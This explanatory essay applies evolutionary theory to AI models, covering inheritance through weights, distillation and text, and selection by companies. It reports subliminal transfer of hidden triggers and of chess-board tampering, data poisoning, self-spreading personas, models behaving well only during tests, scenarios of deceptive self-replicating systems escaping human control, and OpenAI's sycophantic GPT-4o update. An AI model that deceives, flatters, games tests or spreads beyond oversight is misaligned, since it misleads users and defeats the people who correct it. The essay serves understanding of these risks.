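# How populations of AI systems evolve: inheritance, institutions and selection

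## What it means for AI systems to evolve

In biology, evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population from one generation to the next. Populations of AI systems can evolve in this sense too. Companies, armies and hobbyists run many systems at once, and many new systems start from older ones. A developer takes an existing model (the trained network at the core of an AI system, which consists of a long list of numbers called weights), alters it and puts the result to use. Some versions spread to millions of users and developers build further versions from them, while others fall out of use within months. This makes some traits more common across the population and others less common. A trait is a lasting feature of behaviour or ability, such as a habit of flattering users or of refusing certain orders. A variant is a version of a system that differs from others in some trait that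 can pass to later versions.

Biologists call it selection when a trait becomes more common because its carriers spread faster than their rivals. Darwin devised the theory for plants and animals, but its logic doesn't depend on genes or cells, and writers have applied it to machines for more than 160 years.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence, much as people depend on the lower animals. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from his guess and ask when such dependence would favour helpful machines. They also summarise a 1991 essay by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin on artificial life, meaning computer programs with some of the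 properties of living things. Farmer and Belin wrote that the early specimens depended on humans to reproduce and evolve. They thought this partnership could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves, and they urged people to act early, while they could still shape the result.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) moved the idea from artificial life to the AI industry. It argues that as corporations and militaries choose among AI agents, market competition and an arms race will tend to favour agents that spread at human expense. Three years later the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the subject in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they had overstated how near the danger was. All of this work shares Butler's premise that people do the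 copying, or at least control it. Much of the disagreement is about how long that will stay true and how much protection it gives in the meantime.

### Three conditions

Most modern accounts of natural selection go back to a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which in slightly updated wording are:

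1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.
3. Unequal propagation: some variants survive and multiply at higher rates than others.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are an everyday example. A company publishes such a model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One developer fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) to give friendlier answers, another fine-tunes it to write computer code, and both upload the results. *Darwin's LLMs*, a blog post by bturtel, matches this process to the three conditions. The site holds many variants of a few base models. An unmodified copy is identical to its source, and a modified one keeps most of its parent's traits unless the fine-tuning overwrites them. Developers choose models by size, speed and test scores, so some models get millions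 of downloads and others get none. The models multiply without any wish to do so, because people download them for their own reasons.

Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with the ingredients for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of them copied faster and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a drug that slows RNA synthesis. With the drug present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so in twenty minutes the mutant would multiply about a thousandfold and the original about thirtyfold. Without the drug, both doubled every minute. RNA molecules have no desires, and these evolved even though they relied on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. Things that depend on outside machinery for copying can therefore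 evolve.

Lewontin's principles are general in other ways that matter for AI. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission counts as well as genetic inheritance. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection among AI systems would likewise continue without competition for computer chips, though such competition may strengthen it.

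Lewontin's 1970 list of conditions required that fitness itself be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that a heritable trait is enough: if tall parents have more children, and height runs in families, the next generation is taller even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Godfrey-Smith also requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Two chatbots from rival companies may behave alike because both learned from the same web pages, so their likeness is not evidence that either inherited from the other. The test for inheritance is whether a fine-tuned model is more like the model it came from than like the others on the market.

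Godfrey-Smith argues that the conditions for evolution by natural selection don't require variation to be random, though selection may explain less when variation has a direction. AI systems could therefore meet the conditions even though engineers design them on purpose, whereas mutations are random. The point about direction also seems right, because if every laboratory deliberately built the same trait into every new model, the trait would become universal and selection among models would have played hardly any part.

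In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) notes that an AI that designs its own successor might produce something with little in common with itself after a single generation, in which case inheritance would be weak or absent. Replying to a related doubt, Hendrycks argues that rapid progress only packs more generations into a year, and that each version still resembles the one before it. This is plainly correct for a model fine-tuned from another. For a system that a laboratory trains from scratch, it depends on how much of the old data, design and training method the laboratory reuses.

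### Instances, models and lineages

An "individual" is harder to define for AI systems than for pigeons. It could mean a running copy (an instance), the trained model from which many instances run, or a lineage (a series of systems in which later ones inherit weights, data, design or training method from earlier ones). The choice greatly changes the count. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If all of them ran from the same weights with the same instructions, they were 10,000 instances of one variant.

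The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* sets out David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, and interactors, which interact with the environment as wholes and so determine how much copying takes place. Hull called the things that change as a result "evolvers", and an earlier edition of the entry explains that these are usually lineages. These terms fit AI well. Weights are the clearest replicators, instances are interactors because they are what please or annoy customers, and lineages are evolvers. An individual instance may run for seconds and leave nothing behind, but its conduct, added to that of many others running from the same weights, affects whether the company keeps those weights and builds on them.

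AI systems evolve when there are several models and some leave more successors than others. Learning within one training run is development rather than evolution in this sense. Training repeatedly adjusts a single network's weights to improve its score on a fixed objective, so one individual changes, like a puppy growing into a dog, and there is no population in which some variants could leave more successors.

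*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats training and evolution separately. It first determines which differences in the world a language model must represent to predict text as well as possible under one fixed training objective. This analysis does not require a population of models. The paper then examines competition between models, and those results hold only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection among model lineages.

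The boundary between development and evolution is not always clear. Lewontin described tissue repair and tumour growth as selection among cells within one body. A laboratory that trains fifty candidate models, keeps the best five and starts the next round from those is also running selection, even if it regards the process as a single training project. Development also feeds into evolution more directly in AI than in animals, because a copy of a trained model has everything the model learned, whereas a dog's puppies do not inherit its tricks. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists this difference among the reasons why AI evolution could outpace biological evolution.

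### Fitness

A variant's fitness is how much people or machines copy, run and build on it, compared with other variants. A fitter variant is not necessarily a better one. Hendrycks defines fitness as how much a system propagates, and observes that either being useful or merely appearing useful can raise it. Harris uses a narrower measure, the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants, and leaves open whether humans use an objective test or their own judgement to allocate them.

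These measures can disagree. A free model might be downloaded a million times but sit idle on most of those machines, while another model that runs only on its maker's servers handles a billion conversations a week. Which one is fitter depends on whether we count copies or conversations.

Fitness also depends on the environment. The drug-resistant RNA had an advantage only while the drug was present. Similarly, a model that refuses questionable requests might spread among banks but not among hobbyists.

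How quickly a type spreads also depends on how long it takes to reproduce. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. They have the same number of offspring per parent, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of only about 1.41 a day, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population. The same arithmetic could apply to AI models if one company rebuilds its models every three months and another does so once a year.

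### The Price equation

The three conditions describe when selection can operate, without giving the size or even the direction of the overall change. For that, biologists use an equation which George Price published in the early 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that an individual has, z̄ is the population's average, and w is the individual's relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. Δz is the difference in z between an individual's offspring and the individual. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over the parents.

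In the Price equation, the change in the average trait equals a selection part plus a transmission part. The selection part is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission part is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes the transmission part as including every evolutionary process other than selection.

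Suppose that an AI system comes in a cautious variant, which asks for permission before any risky step, and a permissive variant, which goes ahead without asking. Of 100 deployed copies, 80 are cautious and have a fitness of 1.0, while 20 are permissive and have a fitness of 1.5 because customers like getting things done. The cautious copies lead to 80 successors and the permissive ones to 30, so the permissive share rises from 20% to 30/110, or 27.3%.

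Now suppose the company retrains its models before release, and this turns a quarter of the 30 permissive successors cautious. That leaves 22.5 permissive successors out of 110, or 20.5%.

| Variant | Share at start | Fitness | Share after selection | Share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80.0% | 1.0 | 72.7% | 79.5% |
| Permissive | 20.0% | 1.5 | 27.3% | 20.5% |

The Price equation splits the same result into a selection part and a transmission part. Let z be 1 for a permissive system and 0 for a cautious one, so that its mean, z̄, starts at 0.20. Mean fitness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1, and the relative fitness of the permissive variant is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.364. The selection part is 0.2 × 1.364 − 0.2 = +0.0727. Only permissive parents have offspring that differ from them, by −0.25 on average, so the transmission part is 0.2 × 1.364 × (−0.25) = −0.0682. The sum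 is +0.0045. Selection raised the permissive share by 7.3 percentage points, and retraining lowered it by 6.8.

Two strong forces were nearly in balance, so an observer who saw only the start and the end would conclude that almost nothing was happening. The balance lasts only as long as the retraining does. If the company stopped retraining and the fitness values stayed the same, permissive variants would pass half of all deployment in the fourth generation and 90% in the ninth. If it continued retraining, their share would rise slowly to 25% and stay there. To eliminate them, retraining would have to convert more than a third of the permissive offspring in every generation.

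Godfrey-Smith adapts a more extreme case from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals differ in a trait, those with more of it tend to have more offspring, and the trait is strongly heritable (0.74, where 1 would mean that any difference between two parents reappears in full between their offspring). All three of Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, but the next generation has exactly the same composition because offspring tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents.

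A trait's persistence therefore depends on how strong selection is relative to how much the trait changes in transmission. In 1966 the biologist George Williams defined a gene as hereditary information under a selection bias several times larger than its own rate of spontaneous change. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) applies this ratio of selection to change in transmission to problems from the origin of cells to group selection. For an AI company, the ratio suggests two separate questions about any unwanted trait: how much extra copying the trait causes, and how much of it survives the next round of training.

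The equation describes exactly what happened over one interval, but it can forecast the next only if someone also knows the fitness values and transmission pattern for that interval. It also does not distinguish change caused by a trait's effects from change due to chance, which is called drift. For example, a permissive variant might spread because its maker happened to win a large contract on price, and the covariance for that year would include this drift.

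Harris shows that if z is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents, the equation reduces to a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, under which mean fitness can never fall. In the example without retraining, mean fitness rises from 1.10 to about 1.14. This means only that the variants that spread fastest have become more common, which isn't necessarily progress.

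### Breeders and ecosystems

The Price equation does not specify who or what determines fitness values. A hawk that catches slow pigeons and a breeder who selects only fan-tailed ones both create a covariance between a trait and reproduction, and Godfrey-Smith remarks that biologists attach no theoretical importance to the distinction between natural and artificial selection. But the distinction matters a good deal to anyone worried about where AI is heading.

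Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios in their 2026 journal article *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment where humans do not control copying. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry treats this as close to a distinction that he and Simon Friederich had drawn between domestication and blind evolution. He holds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

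It is better to treat the breeder and ecosystem scenarios as ends of a scale than as separate categories. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and alone decides which version to continue, sits near the breeder end. Open-weight models sit further along. Each download is still a human decision, but thousands of strangers make those decisions for different reasons, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. At the far end would be a program that copies itself between machines without anyone's permission, as computer worms already do, and that also varies in ways its copies inherit. Systems can also move along the scale. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that a bred system which learned to deceive people and to replicate could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

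Controlling which systems are copied does not give a breeder full control over their traits. A breeder who picks systems by their test scores gets higher scores, along with whatever other traits go with high scores in that population. In Price's equation, selection changes any trait that covaries with the number of copies a system leaves, including traits nobody chose or noticed. A population can therefore be firmly at the breeder end and still move away from what its breeders want.

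No one has yet put numbers on the scale. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but doubt that governments can act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it, so that a regulator could tell when a deployment had become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication.

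## What is copied from one AI system to the next

Transmission is the second part of the Price equation. Animals transmit most of their traits through genes, while AI systems have at least seven channels, which differ in what they carry and how accurately.

| Channel | What passes | Where variation comes from | Can traits cross between unrelated lineages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The whole trained network | Rounding, if any | No |
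| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, partly altered | New data and rewards | No |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | The blending itself | Rarely, since parents usually share a base |
| Distillation | Behaviour that shows in the outputs, and sometimes hidden traits | Gaps in the outputs, errors in learning | Visible behaviour can; hidden traits apparently can't |
| Text in training data | Facts, styles, characters | Chance loss, editing, filtering | Yes |
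| Recipes and staff | Methods of building a model | Every new training run | Yes |
| Prompts and personas | Instructions, a character to play | Rewording, and the model that reads them | Yes |

### Copied and fine-tuned weights

A copied file of weights is normally identical to the original, including any unnoticed flaws. The usual exception is quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Fine-tuning changes the weights more than quantisation does.

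*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the best map of these two channels. It uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to link each model to the parent named in its record. One family tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct offspring, of which thirteen were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own.

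Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, which are short structured records of details such as licence, languages and task. Related models had more similar metadata than random pairs, and the similarity weakened as the number of generations between them increased. Fine-tuned models therefore pass Godfrey-Smith's test for inheritance, at least in their metadata.

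But sibling models, those fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by two sets of errors, while a parent and child would differ by only one. Developers who fine-tune the same model evidently tend to change its record in the same direction.

Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 14.98% had different licences. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in an order that matched the direction of 84% of these changes. Licences generally changed from restrictive or commercial ones to permissive ones and to "copyleft" ones, which require derived works to stay open. For example, models under Google's Gemma licence often had child models under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms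 on to anyone who receives a derived model, so some of these changes may have broken it. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parents and moved towards English. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. The parent's model card, the page that documents a model, was on average about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derived models had a card with wording that marked it as automatically generated.

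Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are responding to pressures in their environment. However, the licence figures compare parents with their children and don't show whether permissively licensed models left more descendants. In terms of the Price equation, the figures measure transmission rather than selection. Shared software may also explain part of the resemblance between siblings, since two developers who use the same tool get the same tags and boilerplate.

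The larger limitation is that metadata don't measure how a model behaves. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and a model labelled "English" may still answer in French. The family trees are good evidence of which models descend from which, but not of how much behaviour they inherited.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) tested whether abilities are inherited. He kept a language model's 1.5 billion weights frozen and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In each of six generations, the child started from its parent's adapter and learned one new skill, such as answering science questions, from 300 examples. It also practised on 150 examples of older skills, a common precaution against forgetting. After six generations, these lineages answered about 80% of questions correctly across all six skills, and accuracy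 on the first skill they had learned had risen from 85% to 88%. Fine-tuning can therefore pass on abilities almost intact if the developer includes practice on older skills. Gilestro used the practice examples throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much would be lost without them.

### Merging

Developers can also combine two or more trained models into one, most simply by averaging their weights. Laufer and colleagues found that merging is considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving new models from existing ones. Still, Gilestro counts thousands of merged models and notes that some have topped performance rankings.

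Gilestro compares averaging models' weights to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would halve a rare useful trait at every cross until it disappeared. Genes are not diluted this way because offspring receive each one whole or not at all. But if only one of four parent models has a particular change to its weights, averaging leaves that change at a quarter of its strength.

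Whether this dilution does harm depends on the task. Gilestro trained three specialists, in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, from one small base model. A merged model that averaged the three scored 0.65 overall, against 0.59 for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger base model, the merged model only equalled the best specialist, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50.

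Repeated forced merging was much worse. In the six-generation experiment, scores fell from 0.65 to 0.27 in lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every generation. Lineages that could skip merges that lowered their scores finished at 0.79, about the same as lineages that never merged.

Some merges fail because the parents learned incompatible answers to the same kind of question. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same pictures but switched some of the labels for one classifier in each pair. As the share of switched labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Pairs that had learned different but compatible things merged well even after long separate training. But conflict doesn't fully explain the collapse over six generations, because the collapse began at about the same time whether the lineages learned two clashing skills early or late.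 Gilestro could not separate the effect of an adapter's age from the effect of how many skills it held.

The language models in these experiments were merged only with models built from the same base, and taking a plain average of weights makes sense only for networks of the same shape. Merging therefore mostly spreads traits among related models. The experiments also used models with at most 7 billion parameters and often three training runs per condition, so the results are a poor guide to how merging would affect the largest commercial models.

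### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student trained on a thousand polite answers will tend to become polite, whoever built the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that its training data don't visibly contain, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, stating that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite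 animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not between models with different bases, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions, and removed everything to do with letters or spelling. A student with the same base model, trained on what remained, improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers confined the training of both models to certain layers, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, while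 a control that had learned from an ordinary teacher scored 9.3%. Direct training on letter counting took Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

The same group trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on no other prompts. The group also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

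For the main French result and the chess result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number as well as from the numbers it produced. A company that copies a rival's answers may have only the text, so these results are weaker evidence about that case. When the researchers supplied only the numbers, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 to pass on the French habit, and the student's rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

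Nief and colleagues go further and call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs without it.

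One explanation for why the teacher and student need a common ancestor is that models with the same starting weights turn the same bias into the same odd preferences among numbers, so a student that copies those preferences also acquires the bias. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues along these lines, and adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that in small models, random draws from the teacher's distribution of first numbers kept 40 to 92% of the transfer, even though they replaced the original sequences entirely. This is hard to reconcile with the first paper, but the signal may take different forms in different models.

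On this evidence, hidden traits can pass between models in the same family, but not reliably, and they probably don't pass between models that rival companies built separately. The risk is greater for a laboratory that repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on its own models' outputs, because it could filter out every visible sign of an unwanted trait and still pass some of the trait on.

### Text that later models read

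Much of what language models write ends up on the web, where developers of other models collect training data. One model's text can therefore be used to train another without anyone choosing the first as a teacher, even if the two models have no common ancestor.

Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is the clearest case. It became famous for its apparent sincerity and its unusual attitude to humans. Microsoft changed the system within weeks so that users could no longer reach Sydney, but by then its conversations, and much commentary on them, had spread through newspapers, blogs and social media. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked twelve models from five companies for fairy tales about animals, using the instruction "You are Sydney", Bing's original prompt or no system prompt, and collected 4,536 texts. They report that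 newer models can simulate the persona, and give an example in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet, playing Sydney, repeated near-identical phrases much as the original used to.

The corpus is a resource for later study, and Milička and Bednářová don't measure how closely the models imitate Sydney. The models also played Sydney only when instructed to. They inherited the ability to play a character, which is a weaker form of inheritance than a change in how a model normally behaves.

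A few documents may be enough to pass a claim or behaviour on to a model. In 2024 academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that language models later cited the condition as real when users asked for medical information. This case is only suggestive, because a chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers without being trained on them. Gilestro cites firmer evidence from deliberate tampering, where about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much other text as the smallest.

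Text also loses words as it passes through generations of models. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this loss with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. Each generation learns from a pool of text and adds new text to it. A word with frequency p has a (1 − p)^M chance of not appearing in a new batch of M words. For example, a word that occurs once in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. If the batch replaces all the old text, the loss is permanent.

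Under drift, a word's frequency stays the same on average from one generation to the next, but rare forms are the first to disappear by chance.

Riis then adds selection through rules about what gets published. If the models publish whatever they generate, the text settles into a state with no more structure than its short word patterns. If the rules reward quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can persist. A later model trained on the public text moves towards the patterns in that text, so it also inherits the effects of the rules. For example, a rule that only finished proofs get published gives later models good proofs to imitate but removes the failed attempts from which they might have learned how to search. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow these equations literally, and I would not apply the numbers to them.

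### Recipes and staff

A training recipe covers the design of the network, the choice of data, the rewards and the order of the steps. Developers copy it from published papers and shared code, and employees take it with them when they change companies. The recipe doesn't include trained weights, so each new training run starts from new random weights and introduces its own variation.

Behaviour can still reappear without any copied weights. Gilestro trained two small image classifiers on the same task from different random starts. When he averaged their weights directly, the result performed worse than either network, but matching up their internal units before averaging removed almost all of that drop in performance. The two networks had learned much the same thing but arranged it differently. Language models are far larger, and no two companies use identical data, so a shared training method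 should make them less alike than the two classifiers were.

Suppose one company finds that rewarding a model for users' approval attracts customers, and a competitor hires the engineer who set up the rewards. The competitor's model may also learn to flatter users, even though none of its weights or training text came from the first model. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from two companies having the same idea independently.

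### Prompts and personas

Users can copy a prompt exactly, but its effect depends on the model. When Milička and Bednářová gave Bing's original Sydney prompt to Claude 3 Opus, the model refused 59 times, nearly half of all attempts. It readily played the part when given the short instruction "You are Sydney".

Since 2025 observers have described personas that seem to spread through users. The main report is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, for which she read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible cases, mostly Reddit accounts. She describes users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of these personas talked about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Their users posted "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer records meant to restore a particular persona. Some users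 carried a persona over to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Some also published manifestos with the stated aim of getting these ideas into future models' training data.

If Lopez is right, such personas have a form of heredity that doesn't depend on any one model. She tried a few seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the right general kind. Messages that the personas wrote in emojis and symbols conveyed their meaning less reliably. When she asked several models to translate one, they agreed on a vague theme and little else.

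But the evidence is weak. Lopez had no random sample and no comparison group, and people who post about their chatbot's awakening are unlikely to be typical users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that the persona went on to start a project, such as spreading seeds, in about 30% of cases, but a percentage of known cases can't show how common the phenomenon is among all users. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the parasite comparison would predict.

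A simpler explanation for much of the resemblance is that thousands of people were talking to the same model, which may have produced spiral talk for each of them separately. Lopez herself thinks GPT-4o brought up these personas unprompted, and that almost any model will produce one for a user who tries. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a laboratory study that evolved self-spreading ideas among AI agents, noted recurring themes of resonance, persistence and the model as a carrier. Language models may therefore tend towards such themes whether or not anyone passes them a seed. To separate copying from a common tendency, researchers would need to compare users who had received a seed with similar users who had not, and check whether details peculiar to one persona turned up in its supposed offspring.

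### How AI lineages differ from biological ones

A fine-tuned model inherits the faults its parent acquired in training as well as the skills. If a model learns to cheat on tests during training, developers who build on its weights start with that fault. This inheritance fits the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during life, so that a blacksmith's children would inherit strong arms. Biologists rejected his theory as a general account of heredity, but it describes fine-tuning well.

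Engineers can also redesign a system in one step, whereas animal evolution modifies existing bodies and every intermediate form has to survive. A laboratory can throw away a network, design a new one and train it on the old data with the old rewards. This ends the line of copied weights, along with any hidden traits that pass only between models with the same starting weights, but the new system still inherits the data and methods. One system can therefore get its weights from one model, its manner from another model's text and its rewards from a competitor's recipe. In this respect, AI systems are more like bacteria, which pick up genes from unrelated species, than like pigeons or dogs.

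Lost traits are also easier to recover, because developers can keep old weights indefinitely and use them to produce new models. In the six-generation experiment, lineages merged with their own ancestor from three generations back finished at 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those merged with contemporaries.

Fresh human data can restore variety too, much as immigrants do in a small population. Gilestro calculates that when m real examples join each generation's much larger set of machine-made ones, the lineage keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real example per generation keeps two thirds and ten keep 95%, however large the machine-made set is. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real examples. If the item occurs once in 10,000 real examples, a developer who adds 10,000 per generation has only a 63% chance of including it in each generation. Trained networks also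 depart from the formula. When an image generator learned only from its predecessor's drawings, thirty kinds of handwritten digit fell to one within fifteen generations. Preserving all thirty took about 10% real data, roughly twice the share needed in the simulation.

Because traits can be copied through so many channels, unwanted ones are also harder to remove. Deleting a model's weights ends direct descent from them, but text the model wrote may already be in other companies' training data, and its prompts may be in users' files. Microsoft shut Sydney down in 2023, but models that other companies released two years later could still imitate it.

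## How companies select among AI systems

Microsoft decided to remove Sydney from Bing. Companies make similar decisions throughout a model's life, when they alter it, compare it with other candidates, release it, price it and eventually switch it off. Each decision depends on some measure, such as a test score or the number of users, and choosing a model for its high score can also select traits that nobody measured.

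OpenAI made most of these decisions about GPT-4o in under two years. It added the model to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024 and updated it several times, withdrawing one update within days. It removed the model in August 2025, brought it back for paying users and retired it in February 2026.

| Decision | Measure | Trait it favours | What may come along unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward scores | Answers that graders and users rate highly | Flattery |
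| Comparing candidates | Test scores, trials with a few users, leaderboard votes | Skill at the tested tasks, a likeable manner | Habits that no test covers |
| Safety tests | Failure rates on set tasks | Refusing dangerous requests, staying within instructions | Behaving well only during tests |
| Customers' choices | Ratings, usage, subscriptions | Visible usefulness, pleasantness | Faults that customers can't see |
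| Pricing and compute | Cost and time per task | Speed, short answers | Fewer pauses to ask for permission |
| Retirement | Share of users | Broad appeal | Loss of traits that a minority values |
| Imitation by rivals | Published scores, visible outputs | Whatever seems to sell | The original's faults without its private safeguards |

### A reward for pleasing people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version of a ChatGPT model. OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour,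 and whether users like it.

Training a model on rewards is part of its development rather than selection among models. But OpenAI also selects among training methods when it tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one updated model.

The April 2025 update combined several such adjustments, which concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The updated model's sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them.

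Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If one change makes user approval a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If a second change raises that share to a half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Either change alone would have left the frank answer ahead, so a developer who tested them separately would have approved both.

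### Four checks and a release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before releasing it:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured deception and false statements mainly to track progress.
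- Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh its testers' unease against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

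The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. Making a variant the default can make it very common before users have compared it with alternatives. OpenAI spread the flattering variant this way, then decided four days later to remove it.

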